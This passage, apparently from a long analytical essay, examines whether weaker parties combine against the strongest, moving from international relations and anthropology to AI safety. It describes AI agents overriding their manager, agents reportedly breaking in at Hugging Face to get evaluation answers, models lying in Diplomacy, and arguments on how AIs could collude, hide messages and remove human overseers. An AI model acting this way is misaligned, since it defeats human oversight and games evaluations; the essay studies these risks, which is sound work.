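This leaves rather little of the original theory. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, Nexon thought that at most a "weak" version might survive. Nexon explains in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva that this version keeps the pressures Waltz described but no longer claims that they produce a balance. Theories that predict one power will dominate are compatible with the same pressures, so little distinguishes the weak version from its rivals.

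### The enemy of my enemy

Balance-of-power theory starts from strength. Structural balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946, starts from who likes whom, and despite its name it has nothing to do with equal power. Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026), in *Structural balance in complex networks*, review the mathematics. Write +1 for a friendly tie and −1 for a hostile one. A group of three is balanced if the product of its ties is positive:

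- two friends with a common enemy: (+1) × (−1) × (−1) = +1, balanced
- three mutual enemies: (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1, unbalanced

The theory predicts that unbalanced groups will change, so two of three mutual enemies should make peace. If every player has a tie to every other and all groups of three are balanced, either everyone is friends or the network has split into two hostile camps.

Europe before 1914 followed this pattern fairly closely. France and Germany had been enemies since their war of 1870. Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, and by 1894 France and Russia were allies. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Italy fits less well, because it belonged to Germany's alliance, stayed neutral in 1914, and joined the other side a year later in return for promises of territory.

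In 1993 the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett applied a related method to the Second World War. They used 1936 data on border disputes, religion, type of government and other factors to estimate how well each pair of 17 European countries would get along. They then looked for the division into two camps that best grouped friendly countries and separated hostile ones. Of 65,536 possible divisions, the best one put every country on its wartime side except Poland and Portugal.

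That fit is impressive, but the researchers chose two world wars, when Europe did divide into two camps. Across the many kinds of network that Vaccario and colleagues review, the evidence is strongest for the stability of groups of three and weakest for balance across a whole system. Results also depend on how researchers measure balance and which random network they use for comparison.

Even where structural balance theory works, it doesn't show that weak players turn on strong ones. If the three kettle shops are all rivals, the theory implies that two of them should make peace, but it gives no reason to expect those two to be the small ones.

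### Subordinates who restrain leaders

States are rarely under anyone's command, but people in small groups often face a would-be boss directly. In 1993 the anthropologist Christopher Boehm published a survey of 48 small-scale societies, many of them bands of foragers. He argued that their members deliberately kept themselves equal by acting together against anyone who tried to dominate them, and he called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. They usually began with gossip, criticism and ridicule. If those failed, they might ignore the offender's orders, move away from him or expel him, and in extreme cases they killed him.

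The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded both ends of this range among the !Kung of the Kalahari. A hunter who brought back a large animal could expect the others to belittle it so that he wouldn't think of himself as a chief. When one man had killed several people, the community ambushed him. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears. By taking part, they shared responsibility for the killing. Sharing responsibility also makes attacking first less dangerous, because a relative seeking revenge has no single killer to blame.

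These groups generally tolerated skill and even leadership, provided that the leader stayed modest. They acted against bossy or violent conduct, which fits Walt's emphasis on threat better than Waltz's emphasis on power. They also had advantages that states lack. Members talked every day, could watch the offender closely, and had weapons that made even the strongest man vulnerable. But Boehm studied societies that had stayed egalitarian. A group that had failed to restrain its leader would probably look like a chiefdom by the time an anthropologist studied it, so the survey shows how followers can succeed but provides much less evidence of how often they fail.

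### Coalitions in the laboratory

Experimenters can decide who is strong, which removes some of this uncertainty. In 1957 the psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff had groups of three play a board game in which each player moved by the roll of a die multiplied by a personal weight. Players could ally and add their weights. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the strongest player was certain to win if nobody allied, but any pair could beat the third. The two weaker players allied in about two-thirds of the games. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, where the weaker two couldn't win even together, players formed no alliance in most games.

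The first result supports Gamson's prediction over Caplow's, but it can't show whether the weaker players wanted to stop the leader or just get a larger share.

More recent experiments have studied what happens after the coalition wins. For *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) recruited 240 people in Wuhan and put them in groups of four to divide a prize. Three weak players had 4 votes each, and one strong player had 7 or 9. A majority required either the strong player and one weak player, or all three weak players. The computer reshuffled groups and roles over 15 rounds so nobody could build a reputation.

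In some sessions, players agreed on the split when they formed the coalition. In those sessions, the strong player was more likely than a weak one to be in the winning coalition, and having 9 votes instead of 7 made no significant difference. In other sessions, players formed the coalition first and then split the prize by a vote that required more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes.

| Strong player's votes | Share of votes in a pair with one weak player | Can it dictate the split? | What the weak player can expect from the pair |
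|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7/11 = 64% | No | About half the prize |
| 9 | 9/13 = 69% | Yes | Possibly nothing |

A coalition of the three weak players gives each of them about a third. That is less than half but more than nothing, so the weak players should accept a strong partner with 7 votes and avoid one with 9. As predicted, under the delayed split the player with 9 votes joined significantly fewer winning coalitions than the player with 7 and earned less on average. Ke and colleagues call this a paradox of power. Letting players promise a split in advance didn't remove the disadvantage of having 9 votes, presumably because the promises weren't binding.

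The weak players in this experiment avoided the strong one because it could cheat them after they had won. A strong player able to make binding promises would not have given them this reason to avoid it. Players may therefore gang up on the strongest partly to avoid partners who can cheat.

People don't always look that far ahead. *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2019) tested Acemoglu and colleagues' theory of coalitions that purge their own members, using three players with powers of 20, 35 and 45. If the two weaker players eliminated the strongest, the weakest would be due about 36% of the prize, but the middle player would then turn on the weakest. With foresight, the weakest player should hold out for a coalition of all three, even though that pays only 20%.

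In almost every game, fewer than half of the coalitions included all three players. Players with 35 or 45 tended to propose a pair, usually with the player who had 20, and about half of the players with 20 accepted such offers. Coalitions of all three became more common as people gained experience, and slightly more common when the prize was raised from $5 to as much as $50. Jandoc and Juarez conclude that many players begin short-sighted and learn to act more strategically. An experiment with new players could therefore find more attacks on the strongest player than the same people would make once they had experience.

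### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Historians' conclusions about coalitions can depend on the years they study. Austria and Prussia both sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia in 1812, and both joined the coalition against him in 1813. A study that ended in 1812 would show them bandwagoning with the strongest power, and one that began in 1813 would show them balancing against it. Both findings would be accurate, but only a study of both years could connect the switch to Napoleon's losses in Russia.

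Kaufman and colleagues measure how common different distributions of power were by counting the decades each one lasted. One failure to stop a conqueror can lead to centuries of empire, all counted as unbalanced decades, even if the victims had tried hard to balance against the conqueror beforehand. The finding that unbalanced systems were about as common as balanced ones therefore doesn't mean that weak states have a 50% chance of combining.

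Balancing can also succeed without a coalition ever forming. If a strong state holds back because it expects the others to unite, the case looks the same in the data as one in which the others didn't care. Studies that start from wars or alliances are especially likely to miss such cases.

For these reasons, no rate of balancing drawn from history can be applied to a new set of players. History is a better guide to what to find out about them, such as whether the leader threatens them, whether they could win together, and what their partners could do to them afterwards. Whether those conditions hold for AI agents and an overseer is a separate question. Laboratory experiments can vary such conditions one at a time, but only with small stakes. The volunteers in Wuhan took home about 43 yuan each, including 20 for turning up, and those left out of a coalition lost only a share of a prize.

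## The argument over many AIs and the people who oversee them

AI researchers disagree about how a group of powerful AIs would treat the people supervising it. Some predict that AIs with different goals would have no loyalty to each other, so people could set them to check one another. Others predict that these AIs would put their differences aside and combine against people, because people control things that all of them want. Nobody has been able to test either prediction on AIs as capable as the ones it describes, so both rest mostly on argument.

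### Using AIs to check AIs

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, defended the first view. He imagined AI systems that answer questions better than any person could but might give deceptive answers because they had picked up goals of their own. Other, equally capable systems would look for faults in each answer. The standard objection is that the checkers would collude with the system they were checking. Drexler replied that their ability to collude depends on how designers arrange them.

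| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part | Have several systems propose competing answers |
| It survives a defector | One defector ruins it | Use several critics, any of which can expose a false answer |
| The systems share histories and goals | Their histories and goals differ | Give proposers and critics opposed objectives |
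| Any two systems can communicate | Information flows through a few channels | Connect only the systems that need it |
| They interact repeatedly and see each other's moves | Each makes a single decision and sees little | Use fixed models with no memory of earlier problems |
| They all know how the others are placed | They lack this knowledge | Tell each system only what its task requires |

Suppose each of 20 critics has a 10% chance of reporting a false answer. The chance that at least one reports it is 88% if they decide independently, but only 10% if they are copies that always decide alike. Drexler accepts that an overseer must sometimes treat many copies as a single source of information.

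The overseer also has to recognise which report is honest. That is fairly easy if a critic points to a bug that anyone can reproduce. It is much harder if the critic and the proposer disagree about a plan whose results will take ten years to appear.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler extends the scheme from answering questions to taking action. Competing systems propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other systems, specialised agents carry out the steps, and further systems monitor the work. This makes his conditions harder to meet, because an agent that works for days needs memory, can usually see what other agents have done, and often runs on the same model as they do. Drexler called the arrangements that favour collusion unnecessary and often undesirable, but developers have adopted several of them because they make agents more useful.

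### Influence through coalitions

If AIs formed rival blocs, people might keep some influence by joining one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make this argument in their work on the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. People then have a 10% chance of a good outcome if one AI defeats all the others. But if a hundred survive, about ten should share humanity's values, and people could bargain with the rest, much as small states gain influence through alliances.

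The figure of ten assumes that the AIs' values are independent. If developers train them all in similar ways, nearly all might turn out well or nearly all badly, which brings the odds back towards 10%. Ten friendly AIs could also lose to the other ninety unless the ninety were divided. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for several AIs tentative, partly because a long war between the AIs could kill human bystanders.

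Their own model also suggests that there may not be several AIs for long. They assume that the first sufficiently powerful AI will want to disable any later rival. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI trails the first. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 3, the second AI is ready on day 18 and survives. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, it has no chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that the lag will be longer than the attack time, and that defences will take longer than attacks. Either would be enough for a single AI to win. The weaker AIs would share people's interest in stopping it, but only if they learned of the attack in time.

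### Why AIs might unite against people

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, defends the opposite view. An AGI is an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Several AIs of similar ability exist, and they soon become too capable for people to oversee well.
2. Their goals conflict with people's goals and with each other's.
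3. People hold resources that all the AIs want.
4. The AIs can negotiate with each other faster, and in more detail, than with people.
5. Those who take part in more of the bargaining get better terms.
6. The AIs therefore agree on a division that leaves people out.

The essay compares people to a tribe that tries to exploit the rivalry between two colonial powers by offering to help one trap the other. But the two powers talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe, and the target learns of the offer in those talks. The target then makes a better offer, perhaps a concession in a trade treaty the tribe knows nothing about. The powers divide the territory, although they hate each other more than they hate the tribe.

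Rivalry between strong powers can protect a weaker one, but only while the rivalry lasts. For much of the early eighteenth century, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, protected their independence partly by playing Britain and France against each other. They lost much of this leverage after 1763, when France gave up nearly all its territory in North America.

The fourth step is plausible for very capable AIs, but an alliance needs more than fast negotiation. Negotiating quickly helps the AIs find terms they would all accept, but doesn't stop one of them from breaking those terms later. An overseer who can read or cut the AIs' messages is also in a much better position than the tribe.

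The essay describes three more ambitious routes to an alliance, which it presents as plausible but unnecessary. In one, good reasoners converge on the same methods, so each AI could predict the others' choices and cooperate without contact. This extends superrationality from copies to all very capable AIs. But good reasoning is not enough, because two AIs can agree on every fact and still choose differently if their goals differ. Decision theorists also disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as settling another's.

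The AIs could also build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted mix of their own, and hand it all their resources. People couldn't join this deal because they don't know how to specify their values precisely or check that a successor shares them. A successor would solve the problem of broken promises only if the AIs had learned how to specify and verify goals. The essay concedes that each AI might try to sabotage the successor while they were building it.

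The AIs might also hide messages in ordinary text. An overseer could reward an AI for reporting these messages, but the first one the AI reads might contain a convincing argument against reporting them.

### Replies to the balance-of-power objection

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that spreading AIs across many companies and governments won't help if the AIs coordinate, because the danger then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people. He is answering the common objection that no single AI will be able to dominate when there are many. For illustration, he assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year.

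Karnofsky assumes that AIs would coordinate and says little about how that would come about. His calculation therefore shows how dangerous an alliance of AIs would be, not how likely one is. The 300 million copies of one model in his calculation are also very different from the mutually hostile AIs in the common-sense case.

Drexler disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone by default, about how likely AIs are to cooperate against their overseers. Yudkowsky argued that if 20 AIs much smarter than their designer would all gain by cooperating, the designer shouldn't expect to be able to make them betray each other. They would look for a way around the designer's setup, and might find one the designer had missed. The AIs could also predict one another well enough to make deals, but people couldn't predict the AIs well enough to take part.

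Drexler objected that this was a claim about smart entities in general, so a single arrangement in which collusion fails would refute it. Ruling out every such arrangement would take something close to a theorem. Yudkowsky agreed that some set of 20 superintelligences would betray each other, but doubted that developers could find it using current training methods. The logic favours Drexler here, but an overseer has to know which arrangement is safe before relying on it.

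Yudkowsky and Drexler disagreed less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky accepted that developers might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but asked what those AIs could do to prevent disaster when stronger ones arrived perhaps six months later. Drexler proposed using them for engineering, planning and simulated attacks, so that people could build strong defences first. Yudkowsky preferred a single AI that worked on one narrow engineering problem and never thought about other minds, because AIs built to catch each other's lies must be good at reasoning about deception. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long checks between AIs would keep working, and whether people could do enough in that time.

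### What happens after the overseer is gone

AIs that remove their overseer still have to deal with each other. If their goals conflict, each has reason to fear its partners. A reader replying to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares such an alliance to the Axis powers, which would probably have fought each other if they had won.

Suppose two AIs can remove their overseer only by working together, with an 80% chance of success. If they succeed, they have a prize worth 100 to divide, and if they fail, they get nothing. Unless they can make a binding deal, they fight over the prize after removing the overseer and destroy a fifth of it. Each AI can instead stay under supervision, which it values at 30.

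| | Chance of winning the later fight | Expected value of joining | Better than 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI, unequal pair | 30% | 19 | No |
| Stronger AI, unequal pair | 70% | 45 | Yes |
| Either AI, equal pair | 50% | 32 | Yes |
| Either AI, binding equal split | No fight | 40 | Yes |

The two unequal AIs never act together against the overseer, because the weaker one refuses. It refuses because the overseer protects it from the stronger AI, as the strongest player sometimes protected the weakest in Acemoglu and colleagues' purge game. An overseer who relies on this refusal should therefore avoid making all its AIs equally powerful.

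The deterrent also depends on how much the AIs value life under supervision. If they value it at 10 instead of 30, even the weaker AI joins. An AI that expects its overseer to delete it tomorrow has little to lose by joining a dangerous partner.

Two copies of the same AI model may not fear each other if they want the same future for the world, because neither would mind which of them controlled it. But copies that each want their own survival or power would still be rivals with reason to fear each other.

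If AIs could verify one another's commitments, even strangers could form an alliance without fearing their partners. A technique that lets people read an AI's goals might also let AIs read one another's, which would make an alliance against people easier to trust. It might equally help AIs that share some human values find each other and form their own coalition. Fear of partners deters only agents that think far enough ahead, and many of the people in Jandoc and Juarez's experiment didn't.

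### Bargains between AIs and people

AIs and people could also make a deal with each other. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard bargaining model to ask why such a deal might fail. If each side has a 50% chance of winning a war over a prize of 100, and the war would destroy a fifth of it, fighting is worth 40 to each. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40. War happens when the two sides disagree about their chances, or when they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

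Goldstein expects both problems to be severe between AIs and people. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and there are no past wars between AIs and people to learn from. AIs may also become much stronger after making a deal, and then demand better terms.

To see when this makes peace impossible, suppose there are two periods with 100 to divide in each. War destroys a fifth of what is being divided, and the winner of a war in the first period takes what remains in both. The AI has a 10% chance of winning now and a 90% chance later. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 200 = 144 to people. If they wait, the AI can get 0.9 × 80 = 72 by fighting in the second period, so people can expect at most 28 then. Even if the AI gave them all 100 in the first period, their total would be 128, less than the 144 they could expect from attacking. If the AI's later chance were only 50%, waiting could give people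 up to 100 + 60 = 160, and a deal would be possible.

Deals over off-switches and self-improvement are especially difficult because the deals themselves change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes less able to enforce whatever people promised in return. Likewise, people who let an AI improve itself become less able to hold it to its side of the deal.

Limits on a conflict are also hard to agree on. Human enemies often rely on limits that both sides recognise without discussion, called focal points, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. An AI may have no territory or civilians, so there may be few limits that would protect both sides.

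These problems affect an overseer who wants one AI to inform on others. The AI might doubt a promise of better treatment, since the overseer could retrain it once the danger had passed. It would have to weigh that promise against those of the other AIs, which could also betray it. Goldstein suggests that capping increases in AI capabilities and giving AIs a place in democratic institutions could make peace more likely.

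### The overseer as a threat

Walt's theory suggests that agents' willingness to oppose an overseer should depend on more than the overseer's strength. Distance is the only one of his four components of threat with no obvious equivalent for software, though how directly an overseer can intervene comes close.

| Component | What might raise the threat an agent perceives | What might lower it |
|---|---|---|
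| Overall power | One overseer controls every computer the agent could run on | Several overseers must agree before acting |
| Distance | The overseer can intervene at any step without notice | The overseer acts at set review points |
| Offensive capability | It can delete the agent or replace its goals | It pauses the agent and keeps a saved copy |
| Perceived intentions | It punishes honest mistakes or breaks promises | It follows stated rules and explains its decisions |

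Some of the changes on the right would weaken oversight. For example, an overseer that can act only at set times may be too late to stop a fast agent. Keeping a saved copy and following stated rules would weaken it much less, so they are probably better places to start. Reading an agent's messages is harder to classify, since it does the agent no harm unless the overseer later acts on what it finds.

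How threatening a power is to an agent also depends on what the agent wants. Shutdown matters little to an agent that cares only about a task it has already finished. If the agent has a lasting goal, retraining could be worse than shutdown, because the retrained agent might use the same resources to pursue the opposite goal.

All of this assumes that agents respond to threats roughly as states do. An experimenter could test this by giving two overseers equal control over agents' work, but letting one delete agents while the other can only pause them. On Walt's theory, agents should coordinate more against the overseer who can delete them. If agents behaved the same way towards both, the comparison with states would be much less useful.

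### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An overseer would prefer agents that accept correction even when it seems threatening. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a standard definition, under which an AI is corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the default incentives to resist. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of corrigible agents need not be corrigible as a group.

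They start with one agent that can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or block its action. Waiting has a benefit, because the person may block a harmful action, and a cost, because the person sometimes blocks a good one by mistake. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent is willing to wait if

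|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent therefore defers when it is unsure of itself and trusts the person's judgement. With σ and β both equal to 1, it waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. With the other agent switched off, each agent gets 0.49 by waiting and 0.48 by acting, so each is corrigible alone. Together they face these expected payoffs, with agent 1's first:

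| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, the manager might run only one of their campaigns, and each agent expects the other's to lose money. Agent 1 can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without permission. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both to override the manager, although both would expect a higher payoff if both waited.

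The manager and both agents receive the same actual payoff, and they disagree only about which campaign will produce it. An observer who saw both agents override the manager could easily mistake this for an alliance, even though the agents haven't conspired.

Agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together if the value of doing both actions is the sum of their separate values. Any interaction between the actions can break this. For example, with σ and β still at 1, an agent that values its own action at 0.4 will wait when alone, because 0.4 is below the 0.5 limit. If doing both actions adds a bonus of 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 once the other agent acts, so it stops waiting.

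The advertising agents were already close to the limit, at 0.48, so a small change was enough to take them past it. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure in many other kinds of interaction. But they also count a group as incorrigible if an agent prefers to switch itself off without asking, which would worry an overseer much less. Their analysis assumes a single overseer and agents that choose simultaneously and can't communicate.

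Communication might sometimes help the overseer. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' AI systems responding to a cyber crisis. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so a believable message that the other side will wait could keep both from acting. But in the revolt game, the same kind of message could start a revolt.

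Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had earlier studied two agents that can always ask a person for supervision, including a case in which one agent is an adversary of the other. In experiments on 12 tasks, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned Than Individual Agents*, found that teams of agents were better than single agents at achieving business goals but less aligned. This is a different failure from refusing correction, but testing agents one at a time can miss either problem in a group.

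### How a group's aims could grow

Agents with modest aims might also end up in a group whose aims are larger. Anderson argues this in three parts, loosely following a post by Hu and Mallen on how swarms of agents could lead indirectly to a takeover.

The first concerns which agents form groups. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. As agents become more capable, those that still can't succeed alone will tend to be the ones with the most ambitious goals. The second is drift within a group. If members occasionally pick up new goals, a member with an ambitious goal has more reason to spread it. The third is selection. If overseers or chance events keep breaking groups up, the groups that survive will tend to be the most persistent and best hidden.

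Anderson considers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face mixed evidence. The agents seem to have looked for each other mainly after getting stuck, which fits the account of how groups form. They also rebuilt their message board after OpenAI cleared it without noticing what it was. But they stayed focused on getting answers to their evaluation, so their aims didn't grow as the argument predicts.

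Selection is probably the weakest of the three parts, because the groups that persist aren't necessarily the ambitious ones. A group that only tries to get test answers could be very persistent, while one that tries to seize more computers may attract attention and get shut down sooner. The argument from drift also needs evidence that ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones, and Anderson says it is unclear whether they do.

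If goals do spread through a group, agents' fear of their partners becomes a weaker safeguard, because that fear depends on agents keeping goals that conflict. Agents that adopt the group's goal as their own would have less to fight about once the overseer was gone.

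## Strategy-game experiments: do language models turn on the leader?

Strategy games are an easy way to test whether language models combine against whoever is ahead, because researchers can run the same contest hundreds of times and record every move and private message. But a game tests for balancing only if the players can tell who is strongest and can act against that player. Several otherwise informative experiments fail to meet one of these conditions.

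### Voting out a strong player

In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), language models play an elimination game inspired by the television show *Survivor*. Each game has seven players, all different models with anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every player chooses another for a private conversation, makes a speech to the whole group, and secretly votes to remove someone. The player with the most votes leaves. After the last round, the five eliminated players choose a winner from the two who remain.

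As in the truel, these rules give each player a good reason to remove, early on, the opponent who would be hardest to beat in the final.

Over 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 won 68 of the 152 games it played, or 45%, compared with the one in seven expected by chance. A player has to reach the final to win, so GPT-5.5 got there in at least 45% of its games, while a player chosen at random would get there in 29%. Its opponents therefore voted it out less often than they voted out the average player. If they had been balancing against it effectively, they would have voted it out more often.

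The other players may still have turned on GPT-5.5 in particular rounds. Murphy has published the game logs but does not report whether skilled players tended to go out early. One could check by counting how often GPT-5.5 went out in each round and comparing that with chance, which is one in seven in the first round. The later rounds matter more because players are anonymous and there is no scoreboard, so they can judge each other's strength only from what they have seen so far. If GPT-5.5 rarely went out at first but did so unusually often later, the others had probably noticed how good it was. If it rarely went out in any round, the others either didn't try to remove it or let it persuade them not to.

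Murphy reproduces parts of one game, in which the closest thing to balancing was aimed at a group. With five players left, three were voting together. One of the two outsiders voted against a member of this bloc, calling that player its "connective tissue", and the other voted against a different member. The bloc's three votes removed one of the outsiders, and would have done so even if the two had voted together. The bloc removed the remaining outsider in the next round, and then two of its members voted out the third member, much like the winners in Acemoglu and colleagues' purge game.

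In most of the votes in these excerpts, players said they voted against someone for giving vague or evasive speeches, not for being strong. But in the final, the eventual winner assured the jury that one earlier vote had nothing to do with talk of a "jury threat", the *Survivor* term for a player who would probably win the final vote. At least some players had therefore considered removing likely winners, though we can't tell from one game how often they acted on this.

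The jury's votes show a different kind of bias. Eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 for Anthropic finalists, the latter too small to distinguish from chance. The names were anonymous, so jurors can't have been following a company label. They may have recognised a familiar style, or models with similar training may like the same kinds of speech, which would be correlated behaviour. OpenAI's finalists also got about 61% of the votes from other developers' models, so jurors showed no sign of trying to hold back the most successful developer. However, jurors have nothing left to win, so their votes are weak evidence about balancing either way.

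### Factions that follow labels

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents do see labels. In their exclusion game, 9, 12 or 25 agents from several model families vote each round on whom to remove, and removing an agent requires about two-thirds of the votes. The whole group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of its smallest original family before time runs out. No agent gains anything by surviving or by protecting others from its own family.

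Del Giudice and colleagues ran 50 games for each version of this game and of a second one in which agents elect a leader. When agents could see which family everyone belonged to, they formed factions along family lines in all 12 versions, but no factions appeared when they couldn't. The researchers then gave agents false labels in another 12 versions, and the factions followed the false labels instead of the actual models. Colour names such as "teal" and "coral" had the same effect.

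This can be reconciled with Murphy's finding that models favour their own developer without any labels. Del Giudice and colleagues also found that models assign slightly higher probability to text written by their own family, whether or not they see labels. Such a small preference could sway some votes in a final between two players without splitting a whole group into factions.

Some groups contained families of unequal size, so the smaller families could in principle have combined against the largest, but the voting rule made this hard. In a group of nine divided 4, 3 and 2, a removal takes six votes, and the two smaller families have only five. In a group of twelve divided 4, 3, 3 and 2, the three smaller families have exactly the eight votes needed, so a single dissenter among them would block the removal. The agents also had no reason to fear the largest family. The main results measure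 how closely agreement followed the labels, not which family lost members first.

Because of this finding, an experimenter looking for balancing who saw two small families vote together against a larger one would need to shuffle the labels and check whether the same agents still voted together.

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a better test, because everyone can see who is ahead. Seven powers fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. Players negotiate, then write their orders in secret. Every's *AI Diplomacy* explains that all units are equally strong and there is no luck, so a power often needs an ally's support to overcome an opponent.

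Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy. They tested each model as France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. After every round of negotiation, players rated their relationships with one another from −2 (enemy) to +2 (ally). These ratings fell steeply as a power gained supply centres, with Claude Opus 4 the only exception. This is probably the clearest sign from these games that language models respond to a leader's strength.

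Hostile ratings of a growing France don't show that the models balance against the strongest power. A power can rate France as an enemy without attacking it. The number of centres is also fixed, so a growing France sooner or later takes some from its neighbours, and a power that has just lost two centres to France has reason to call it an enemy however strong it is. Comparing powers that France had attacked with powers it had left alone would help separate the effect of France's strength from the effect of its attacks. Waltz's theory predicts that even a distant, untouched Turkey would become hostile, while Walt's predicts that most of the hostility would come from powers that France threatened. The model o3 kept good relationships while it had a large army, so strength alone wasn't enough to make enemies.

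Good relationships may have limited o3 in another way. On a scale that combines survival, supply centres and early victory, it outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, a gap that was no longer statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, weaker players can restrain a leader by befriending it, without forming a coalition. But the gap would also narrow if negotiation helped Kimi-K2.

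A coalition against the leader would need its members to keep their word. Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises four models made over eight games each. They used GPT-4o to identify each promise and check it against the next set of orders.

| What the model promised | Share of promises broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10–30% |
| Not to attack, or to help defend | 19–49% |
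| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support another power's units | 66–76% |

Stopping a leader mostly takes joint attacks and support, and models broke these kinds of promises most often. If three powers each had a 35% chance of keeping such a promise and acted independently, all three would keep their promises only about 4% of the time. Models probably broke some promises by accident, since a failure to act counted as a broken promise and between 6% and 14% of the orders in the main tests were invalid.

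Weak play could also explain a lack of balancing, since an opponent that hardly moves can't do much to stop a leader, even if it tries. With the original instructions, the model Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay where they were 59% of the time. Instructions that pushed it to attack cut this to 24%. With the same aggressive instructions, Devstral-Small won 9 of 10 games as France, up from 3 of 10.

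Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily a player could win over hostile opponents. They set up a position in which all six other powers, played by Mistral-Small, considered Turkey an enemy, and gave Turkey one round of negotiation to change their minds. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had little effect. Lies improved the relationship 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey Turkey did so 31% of the time. Historical leaders such as Qin broke up coalitions with bribes and separate deals, but a leader facing AI agents might be able to do it with a forged instruction. The experiment measured relationship ratings over a single round, so it doesn't show whether the other powers would have stopped attacking.

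At least one coalition against a leader reportedly worked. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025) describes a game in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, looked likely to win. o3 led a "stop Germany coalition" while secretly protecting Germany from elimination, and then won the game itself. Protecting Germany made sense for o3, because the others would have been freer to turn on o3 once Germany was gone. Similarly, Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy* reports that o3 persuaded Claude to abandon its ally Gemini in the hope of a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won.

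Both stories fit Kaufman and colleagues' point that an alliance against the old leader can clear the way for a new one. But Every picked this game as a highlight from the dozens it ran, so it shows that a language model can organise a coalition against a leader, not that models usually do.

### Why blocking a leader is expensive

In some games, a player who stops the leader loses more than it gains. *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark*, by the GitHub user lechmazur, is a race between three players who talk in public and then secretly choose to move 1, 3 or 5 steps. Players who choose the same number don't move. To block the leader, a player therefore has to guess the leader's number and give up its own move.

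Suppose the finish is at 20, the leader is on 15, and two followers, X and Y, are both on 12. The leader needs a 5 to win and chooses it.

| X chooses | Y chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | The leader wins |
| 5 | 3 | The leader stays on 15, X stays on 12, Y moves to 15 |
| 3 | 5 | The leader stays on 15, X moves to 15, Y stays on 12 |
| 5 | 5 | Nobody moves |

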